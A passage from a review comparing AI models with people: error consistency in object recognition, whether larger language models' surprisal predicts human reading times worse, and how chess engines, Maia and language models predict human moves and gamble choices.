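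The highest error consistency any model could reach is 0.674, and reaching it requires an accuracy of 67%. This trade-off between accuracy and error consistency holds however a system recognises objects, so a single ranking cannot reward both perfect accuracy and perfect agreement with people.

But current models are not close to this limit. A model with 78% accuracy could still score at least about 0.45 by giving the best possible answers in roughly two-thirds of the conditions and perfect answers in the rest. OpenCLIP scored 0.28 at that accuracy, so it could have made much more humanlike errors without becoming less accurate.

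Wolff and his co-authors also write that a machine with superhuman accuracy "is bound to use features that humans do not use", but this doesn't follow from the trade-off. The people in the experiment had a fifth of a second to look at each image, and the researchers note that people would make fewer errors with more time. A person given ten seconds would be more accurate than the participants while using only human vision. A network could likewise be more accurate than them by using the same features as people, without the errors people make when their concentration lapses.

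The claim is more plausible for pictures so distorted that people can hardly recognise anything in them, because a network that succeeds there must be using information that people miss. *LAION-C* includes such pictures. It introduces six unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that are themselves photographs, or covering it with stickers. Its 19 participants had two and a half seconds to view each picture and earned a bonus for accuracy.

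The best networks did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and much better on the other three. When the researchers trained one network on pictures with these distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on pictures broken into bent vertical lines, and from 25% to 67% on pictures covered with stickers. So the pictures contained a lot of information that the network had not used before. The researchers think it probably learned to use cues that people don't.

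The LAION-C paper concludes that better performance now indicates less human-like vision, but its measurements suggest only that networks had not become more human-like as they became more accurate. Error consistency between the newer networks and people covered the same range as it had for older networks on other pictures.

### Silhouettes and the newest models

A few models appear to beat people at recognising objects while still failing on the same ones people do, which suggests that superhuman accuracy doesn't always require non-human features. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, 34 models beat the average observer, and four of these also matched the average error consistency between two people, which was 0.49. All four were closed models, which companies offer as a service without releasing the weights.

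| Model | Accuracy | Error consistency | Gave the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.49 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.48 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.47 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.39 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.37 | 76% |
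| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.33 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.32 | 71% |

Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 of the 80 silhouettes correctly but gave the most common human answer for 65. So when the most common human answer was wrong, Opus 4.6 gave that answer more often than the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 named 66 correctly but gave the most common human answer for only 57. Sonnet 5 was therefore more accurate, but Opus 4.6 was better at predicting how these ten observers would answer.

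Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38. Much of this correlation comes from models that were inaccurate and made mistakes unlike people's. Among the 23 closed models, the correlation based on published scores was close to zero. Newer models weren't consistently more or less human-like. Error consistency rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it fell sharply from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

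Model size did not explain the differences. LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters that uses CLIP to process images, was slightly less accurate than people, but its error consistency of 0.45 was higher than that of any open model that beat people on accuracy. Athreya and Malladi attribute the differences to training, but the companies behind the closed models don't publish enough detail to show which part of the training matters.

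Eighty pictures are too few to measure small differences reliably. Geirhos and colleagues point out that when observers are usually right, their few errors provide most of the information about how they differ, and Opus 4.6 made only 18. The confidence interval for its consistency with people includes 0.49, the average consistency between people, so it matched that average but did not clearly exceed it. The pictures and the ten observers' answers have been public for years, and some of the closed models may have been trained on them.

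The models described as "more accurate than people" beat the observers' average of 72%, but individual observers ranged from 59% to 84%, and only GPT-5.4 Pro beat the best of them. This result also doesn't show that models are better than people at vision in general. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks that require looking back and forth across a picture, such as counting faces or separate regions. Three people solved 96% of the problems on average, while GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved 9 out of 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.

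### Mild and severe distortion

Scores on model-vs-human average over many kinds and strengths of distortion, which can hide differences between them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore sorted the benchmark's pictures by how hard people found them. Their difficulty score is

Δ = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation for undistorted pictures)

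The means and the standard deviation are calculated from people's accuracies after converting them to log-odds. Suppose people are right on 95% of undistorted pictures and 75% of noisy ones. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If the standard deviation is 0.6, Δ is about −3.1. A blur that lowers accuracy by the same amount has the same Δ, so the researchers can compare the two distortions.

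The scores fell into four groups, for pictures that were almost undistorted, mildly distorted, severely distorted, and so distorted that people could only guess. The researchers left the last group out of the comparison with networks because guesses don't show how people see. People's errors depended more on how difficult the pictures were than on the type of distortion. When the distortion was mild, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, but their errors had less in common when it was severe.

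The study compared convolutional networks such as ResNet, Vision Transformers, and image-text models such as CLIP. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Vision Transformers divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them. The researchers scored each network by combining its error consistency and how often it gave the same wrong answer as a person, then dividing the result by the agreement between people.

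| Distortion | Most like people | Least like people |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Image-text models and convolutional networks | Vision Transformers |
| Severe | Image-text models and Vision Transformers | Convolutional networks |

Vision Transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but their errors were less human-like under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, their errors were more human-like than those of the convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blurred and noisy pictures. A study that tested only one level of distortion could therefore have found either family more human-like, depending on the level. At both levels, people agreed with one another more than with any network.

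Some of the reversal may come from unequal accuracy. The researchers matched the distortions by how hard people found them, but a picture that is moderately hard for a person can be nearly impossible for a convolutional network. If people are right on 60% of the pictures and the network on 15%, the network's error consistency can't exceed about 0.21, even if people also get right every picture the network does. Dividing by the agreement between people does not correct for this.

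Newer models differ from people even in which distortions they can identify. *DistortBench* (2026) tested how well people and models that answer in words could name the distortion in a picture, rather than the object. People recognised the over-smoothing left by noise removal 83% of the time, while the models averaged 26%. Distortions that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for these models either.

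Training data could also explain part of the image-text models' lead. The LAION-C researchers found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a large collection of web images used to train several of these models. A classifier trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs is first exposed to such distortions in the test. Xu and her co-authors compared existing models, so their results can't show how much of the lead comes from learning from captions and how much from training on distorted pictures.

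## Do language models that predict text better also predict how people read?

People spend longer on some words than on others, and reading experiments measure this time for nearly every word of a text. A language model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. In studies up to about 2021, the models that predicted text best usually also predicted reading times best. Since then, most studies of English have found that, among larger models, those that predict text better predict reading times worse.

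### Surprisal

Surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, holds that a word takes longer to process the less predictable it is. The measure of unpredictability is surprisal:

s(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words)

A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

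Because of the logarithm, small differences in probability matter when words are improbable. According to the review *Prediction in reading*, a fall in probability from 0.1 to 0.05 should slow a reader as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5. If reading time depended linearly on probability, the first fall would have only a tenth of the effect of the second. Shain, Meister and colleagues found support for the logarithm across several collections of reading data (*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, 2024). Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues found that surprisal improved predictions of reading times in all 11 languages they tried (*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, 2023).

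Researchers measure reading time in two main ways. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. Most of the studies below use two English collections of reading times, Natural Stories and Dundee. For Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace. For Dundee, an eye tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

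### Scoring a language model

Long words take longer to read whatever the context, so researchers begin with a baseline regression that predicts reading times from properties such as a word's length, its position in the sentence and often its frequency. They then add the model's surprisal and see how much the predictions improve. The score is the average gain in log-likelihood per word:

Δ = average of [ln f(t | baseline and surprisal) − ln f(t | baseline)]

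Here t is the time a person took, and f is the probability density that the regression assigns to that time. Difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next, so *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) also includes the previous word's length, frequency and reading time in the baseline.

The gains are small. If surprisal reduces a regression's typical error from 100 to 99 milliseconds, Δ is ln(100/99), or about 0.01. Reading times vary for many reasons unrelated to predictability, so researchers need a lot of data to tell models apart.

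Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. It is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits. A model with an average surprisal of 5 bits has a perplexity of 32, as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words each time.

### How a better model can fit worse

Suppose a text contains the words "the", "although" and "Tupelo", the Mississippi city where Elvis Presley was born. The numbers below are invented and don't account for differences in word length.

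| Word | Reading time | Weaker model's surprisal | Stronger model's surprisal | Prediction using weaker model | Prediction using stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 210 ms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 210 ms | 210 ms |
| although | 230 ms | 6 bits | 6 bits | 230 ms | 245 ms |
| Tupelo | 260 ms | 12 bits | 6 bits | 260 ms | 245 ms |

With the weaker model, a regression of 200 ms plus 5 ms per bit predicts all three times exactly. The stronger model was trained on many more texts about Presley, and it gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/4,096. That halves the word's surprisal, so at 5 ms per bit the predicted time for "Tupelo" would be 230 ms, which is 30 ms too short.

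The regression can partly make up for this by adding more reading time per bit. The best line is now 192.5 ms plus 8.75 ms per bit, which predicts a reading time 15 ms too short for "Tupelo" and 15 ms too long for "although". The stronger model therefore predicts reading times less accurately, even though it predicts the text better.

If the stronger model had halved the surprisal of every word, the fit would not have changed, because the regression would have doubled its estimate of the reading time added per bit. Better prediction worsens the fit only when the model improves on words that people still find hard.

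### The rise and the reversal

Goodkind and Bicknell reported in 2018 that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to a language model, improved predictions of reading times more when the model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. The relationship was linear. Two later studies found similar trends with newer designs, including small Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

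Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, then tested 17 existing models trained on large amounts of text. They came from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT) and ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, the larger the model, the worse its surprisal fitted reading times, on both Natural Stories and Dundee. These were all base models, and training a model further as an assistant can also change its fit.

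In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for the point at which better text prediction starts to go with worse prediction of reading times. They used Pythia, a family of eight models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. Most of the models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and at that point size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, each model fitted reading times worse than the next smaller one.

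They also trained a set of smaller models. Among the smallest, those that predicted text better also fitted reading times better, and the relation reversed only above a certain size. The early and later studies therefore found opposite relations because they tested models in different size ranges.

Two billion tokens is still far more than anyone reads or hears while growing up, so the best fit doesn't come when a model has had as much experience of language as a person. Wilcox and colleagues put a child's exposure at no more than about 11 million words a year. At that rate, two billion tokens would take more than a century.

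### Names and rare words

The 2022 study by Oh and Schuler also found that the regressions predicted too little reading time for nouns and adjectives, especially names, and that the shortfall was greater with larger models. For most of the worst-affected groups of words, the largest models' average surprisal was over 2 bits lower than the smallest models'. For modal verbs such as "could", the difference was under 1 bit, and the regressions using larger models predicted too much reading time, as with "although" in the example.

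Names also affect people and models differently. Earlier experiments found that people take longer to read a name such as "Elvis Presley" than a common noun such as "a singer", perhaps because the name brings more associations to mind. But a language model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis".

*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) offers a more general explanation, that large models are too good at predicting rare words of any kind. They tested 25 models on four collections of reading times, and greater model size worsened the predictions of reading times most for the rarest fifth of words. Their baseline regression already included word frequency, so the reversal does not arise just because the regression had no other way to account for rare words.

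Copies of the Pythia language models saved during training show how the fit to human reading times changes. In the first few hundred steps, models of every size mostly learn to predict common words. They learn rare words later, which improves the fit until about two billion tokens of training. After that, the larger models become better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words, and the errors in predicted reading times start to grow, fastest for the largest models.

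To see what information the larger models were using, the researchers cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The cuts hurt the larger models' predictions more, so these models had been getting more from distant words. But even with nine tokens, they still predicted rare words better than smaller models did, which means they had also learned stronger links between nearby words.

### Too much memory?

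*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) attributes large models' advantage over people in predicting text to two kinds of memory. The models retain far more facts and phrases from their training than people do, and they can retrieve any earlier word in a text exactly, however far back it appeared. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, but people do not speed up nearly as much when they reread it as they would if they remembered it word for word.

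Some of the best evidence about long-term memory comes from specialist texts. Oh and Linzen report that some training on biology and physics textbooks makes a model better at predicting how experts in those fields read, but too much makes it worse. We would expect this if the model's knowledge first approached an expert's and then exceeded it.

The evidence about short-term memory is less consistent. Several studies found that models fitted reading times better when their access to earlier words was limited, but one found that giving models a fading memory made the fit worse. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), GPT-2 models fitted reading times best overall with the most context. As the context grew, the fit first got worse and then improved, particularly for larger models. This pattern may explain why shortening the context helped in some earlier studies.

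People also slow down sharply at sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, but language models predict only a mild slowdown. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test: estimate how many milliseconds each bit adds to reading time in ordinary sentences, then apply the same rate to these misleading ones. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model can keep several readings of a sentence open at once, whereas people commit to one and have to go back if it is wrong. If so, part of the mismatch comes from how people process sentences, and using a model with less knowledge would not remove it.

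### Had the models already seen the texts?

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, tested and rejected a simpler explanation, which was that the models had memorised the test texts. Many of the stories and articles in reading experiments are available online, so a large model might have learned them during training.

Researchers searched two large training collections for the longest word-for-word overlap with each passage from five reading experiments. Only some passages from one experiment appeared in full, most fewer than ten times among billions of tokens. The researchers then trained three new models on 20.9 billion tokens of text that never shared more than 11 tokens in a row with any passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse in all five experiments.

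Finally, they deliberately trained the new models on the test passages. The fit got worse, most for the larger models, so heavy memorisation would exaggerate the reversal even though it doesn't cause it. The search could not detect paraphrases, but a paraphrase would help a model much less with predicting the exact next word.

### Simple word sequences

Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times mostly follow very simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts a word from the few words before it by counting how often the whole sequence occurs in a large collection of text. A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a trigram model uses two.

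Language models pass through a similar stage early in training, when their predictions come to resemble those of bigram and trigram models, before moving away as they learn more complex patterns. In Pythia, this resemblance peaks at around two billion tokens, the same point at which surprisal best fits reading times. Across the Pythia models and their checkpoints, the resemblance to bigram surprisal correlated at 0.99 with how well surprisal tracked the time people first spent on a word in one eye-tracking dataset, and at 0.97 in another. Two other model families gave similar results.

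The proposed reason is that the eyes move on before the brain has finished processing what it has read. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, including at least 110 preparing the eye movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that a reader starts preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after first seeing the previous one. At that point, the brain is still producing the N400, an electrical response associated with activating a word's meaning, and has not yet fitted the previous word into the sentence. It may only have a prediction based on the last word or two ready by then.

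The correlations are striking, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Saved copies of one model are not independent, and anything else that peaks at around two billion tokens would also correlate with the fit. The study also did not control for word length or frequency, so a model's predictions can correlate with reading time just by reflecting how common a word is. The best neural models tracked reading times slightly better than the n-gram counts did, so they must capture something the counts miss. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that n-grams explain all effects of context on reading.

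### Looking inside the larger models

All of these results use a model's final output. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) instead passed the representation at each layer to the model's output step, skipping the layers in between. This gives word probabilities, and therefore a surprisal, for every layer.

They did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table shows the average gain from surprisal, multiplied by 1,000. In the Maze task, people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next, which takes longer than ordinary reading.

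| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

The last layers were usually the worst at predicting ordinary reading. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer of each model, larger models generally fitted as well as smaller ones or better, but they still fitted worse on the Maze task with Natural Stories.

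Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours large models somewhat, because they have more layers to choose from. But in models with at least a billion parameters, typically around 80% of the internal layers beat the best final-layer score in their family, so the improvement did not depend on a few layers that scored well by chance.

As with CLIP and similarity judgements, a poor score can reflect how the representation is read out more than the representation itself. This finding also fits the n-gram account, since surprisal from early layers closely resembled bigram surprisal. But a large model's actual predictions are still a worse guide to reading times than a small model's, and a researcher who wants to use the large model has to find out which layer to take surprisal from.

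### Chinese, and exceptions in English

The reversal does not appear in every text. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on eye-tracking data from three kinds of text. The table below shows the gains for total reading time late in training. The gains depend on the amount of data, so they can be compared only within a row.

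| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, medium-sized ones did best on the news, and the largest did much worse than the rest on the encyclopedia articles.

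Genre alone can't explain this difference, although a detective story needs fewer facts than an encyclopedia. The novel is a translation of Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and the reversal does appear when people read the English original, even with the three small models that Oh and colleagues trained on 20.9 billion tokens. The language, the readers or the way the researchers divided Chinese text into words may also matter.

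The Chinese results also limit the n-gram explanation, because they show that a model can move away from simple word statistics without fitting reading times much worse. In the largest model, resemblance to trigram surprisal fell by the same amount on the novel and the news, but the fit to reading times dropped from its peak by only 1% to 3% on the novel, compared with 24% to 41% on the news.

Results in other languages are mixed. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested multilingual models on 13 languages and found that an internal layer usually predicted reading better than the last one, but larger models still did worse in several languages. In English, *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* reports that the second-smallest GPT-2 model consistently predicted reading better than the smallest on OneStop, a large eye-tracking collection released in 2025. The smallest model had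 come first in most earlier work.

### Brain imaging

Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested whether the reversal also appears in brain activity. They used surprisal from the same three model families as the 2022 reading study to predict activity in the brain's language areas, as measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rises in active parts of the brain.

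In one dataset, 78 people listened to the Natural Stories texts. In the other, which was much smaller, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Larger models predicted brain activity significantly worse in both, although the trend was less regular than for reading times. When the researchers averaged the data across participants, the trend remained significant only for the listeners. The evidence from the second dataset is also weaker because the researchers used the surprisal of each sentence's last word to represent the whole sentence.

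Other studies have found that larger models predict brain activity better, but they used the models' internal representations instead of surprisal. Surprisal is a single number per word, whereas a representation contains many numbers, and a regression can use whichever of them help. Larger models also tend to have longer representations, so Kuribayashi and colleagues warn that such comparisons may confuse the effect of a model's size with the effect of giving the regression more numbers to use.

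Michaelov and Bergen reported in 2026 that surprisal from better language models predicts the N400, a brain response, better, but does not predict reading times better. The N400 peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The eyes have usually moved on by then, so the N400 may reflect more of the context than the first glance does.

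## Do models that make better decisions predict human decisions better?

Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and there are records of more than a billion online games between rated players. Researchers can therefore measure both how well a program plays and how often it predicts the move a person made. Programs built to win predict human moves fairly poorly, and much weaker programs trained on human games predict them better.

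A chess rating summarises a player's results. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. On Lichess, the site that supplied most of the data below, the average rating in 2020 was 1525, and a tenth of players were rated above 2000.

### Stockfish, Leela and Maia

Stockfish chooses a move by looking ahead. It tries the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to a set depth, and scores the positions it reaches. It then picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. In 2020 it still scored positions with rules written by human experts.

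Given a position, Leela's neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores the promising moves further. Leela learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) adapted Leela's network to make Maia. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between people in that band. Each version learned to predict the move the person made, whether or not it was good. Maia predicts the move to which its network gives the highest probability, without searching.

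They tested Maia, 15 search depths of Stockfish and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. They used about 500,000 positions for each rating band, leaving out the first moves of each game, which players often memorise, and moves made in a rush. The table shows where some of the programs did best. Leela's ratings are on its own scale and are not comparable with people's.

| Program | Players it matched best | Moves matched |
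|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia's worst score was 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated ones. No version of Stockfish or Leela did better than that on any group of players.

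Among chess programs built to win, stronger ones only sometimes predicted human moves better. Leela matched far more human moves as it progressed from near-random play to superhuman strength. But Stockfish matched human moves more often at a search depth of 1 than at 5, and about equally often at depths 11, 13 and 15, despite clear differences in strength.

### Strong engines and strong players

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, repeated the comparison on newer games, with players in three groups by strength.

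| Program | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Both Stockfish and Leela matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. This would happen even with a program that always plays the best move. Such a program matches a person whenever that person also finds the best move, so its score measures how well the people play. If strong players find the best move 45% of the time and weak players 37%, the program scores 45% and 37%, although it isn't adapted to either group.

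This also helps explain why making a program stronger eventually stops improving its match with human moves. A deeper search mostly changes the program's choice in positions where the best move is hard to find, and most people miss that move. The extra depth is more useful for predicting strong players. Going from depth 3 to depth 15 raised Stockfish's match with the strongest group by almost four points, but with the weakest group by less than one.

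The better program for predicting moves can therefore depend on how strong the players are. Maia 1100 was 11 points ahead of Leela 3200 on the weakest players but two points behind on the strongest.

### What a forecaster needs to know

The best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but a person's next move also depends on who is playing and how the position arose, since players tend to follow through on their plans. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about three percentage points.

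Maia-2 replaces the nine separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Its average accuracy was 53.3%, against 51.4% for the best of the original versions. Its predictions also change more steadily with rating. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it assigned to the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) gave a simple model inputs that track strategies people learn from textbooks, such as controlling the centre, castling early and not moving the queen too soon. They report a 25% improvement over Maia, but only for intermediate players' openings, which the other studies mostly leave out, so it is unclear whether textbook strategies would help as much later in the game, when players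 face positions they have never studied.

Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is now the most accurate general predictor of human chess moves. It matched 57.1% of moves in a set of fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. This test has no published noise ceiling, so it is hard to say how much more accurate a model could be.

Monroe and colleagues also put their network design into Leela, which gained over 100 rating points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that playing strength and fit to human play need not conflict. This is true of the design, but Maia-3 learned from people's games and Leela from its own, so the result doesn't show that a single set of move choices can be both the strongest and the most human-like.

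### When looking ahead helps

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even a short search made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. But people do look ahead, and Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search can help if it stays close to the moves people tend to play. Their search repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

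Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the estimated result of move a, P(a) is the probability Maia gives it, n(a) is how many times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The prediction is the move the search tried most. A large c keeps the search close to Maia's predictions, and a small c lets it follow the estimated results. The table shows the percentage of moves matched.

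| Players' rating | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

A little search improved the predictions, but too much made them worse. A smaller c best predicted stronger players' moves, as expected if they calculate more. With some settings, the model beat the version without search in over 90% of games and also predicted human moves better, so playing strength and predictive accuracy rose together over part of the range.

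Search can also make a program's playing strength more human without much changing how often it matches human moves. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a program called Allie that searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Search raised its overall accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared among players rated 2300 or more. But in games against people rated around 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 with search and 2136 without it. A program can match human moves well and still be much too weak, because a few blunders can lose a game even though they are a small share of its moves.

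Search improves predictions most for the strongest players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, had Stockfish score each one, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For players rated over 3000 in fast games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, negative log-likelihood improved by less than 1%, but this is weak evidence about search because most of those positions had no Stockfish scores.

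A better test compared two versions of the network that differed only in whether they received the scores. The scores improved the fit by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those rated above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

Some top accounts may secretly use engines, which would make Stockfish look like a good model of people, so Carlson removed known engine accounts and those flagged for breaking the site's rules. He found a similar pattern in the board game Go, where search helped predict professionals but not amateurs. Search helped about as much for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs were available to copy.

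### Predicting a mistake without losing the right answer

A chess program that predicts a beginner's blunder may still represent what it needs to find the best move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied over a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating setting and the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's internal representations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting.

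The researchers then retrained only Maia-2's output layer to choose the best move. On new positions of the same kind, at the lowest ratings, it found that move 83% of the time, up from 14%. The earlier layers already had the information needed to find the best move, but the original output layer used it to predict what a weak player would do. This result is about Maia-2 and doesn't show that beginners themselves notice the threats they fail to answer.

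### Choosing a gamble and predicting who will take it

Choices between gambles raise the same issue in a simpler form. Suppose a person can have $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the second option is worth $5 on average. Judged by expected value, a person should take the gamble. This is a normative claim, meaning a claim about how people should choose. A descriptive claim is about how people do choose, and many prefer the certain $4.

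*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models from 2024 on 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. The models had to predict one person's choice, predict the share of people choosing each option, or make the choice themselves. They either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. All five were post-trained, which may itself affect how well a model predicts people.

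The table gives the correlations for predicting one person's choice. For comparison, people's own choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value.

| Model | With people, immediate | With people, reasoning | With expected value, immediate | With expected value, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
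| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value on about 97% of problems. The published figures imply that most people did so on only about 74%. GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as its predictions of someone else's choices.

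Even so, reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, because people pick the better gamble more often than not. But past a certain point, becoming more rational stopped helping. GPT-4o followed expected value much more closely than Llama-3-70B but predicted people's choices no better. A model that always picks the better gamble can match people's choices only when they pick it too.

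### Too sure of the answer

With reasoning, the average squared error rose from 0.114 to 0.163 for Llama-3-70B and from 0.137 to 0.160 for GPT-4-Turbo, although both models' correlations with people improved. After reasoning, the models gave the same answer to a given problem nearly every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose alike. If 60% of people choose an option, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16 even though it picks the more popular option.

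A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that always predicting an even split would have given an error of about 0.05, lower than any model's error. But the models' answers did contain useful information. Moving GPT-4-Turbo's predictions closer to 50% by the best amount would have reduced its error to about 0.03. Part of the failure was therefore overconfidence, which a fitted readout could correct.

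Telling the model to expect less rational behaviour also improved its predictions. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a monkey was choosing, its predictions correlated at 0.63 with people's choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when they described the chooser as a man or woman of a given age.

### People overestimate one another too

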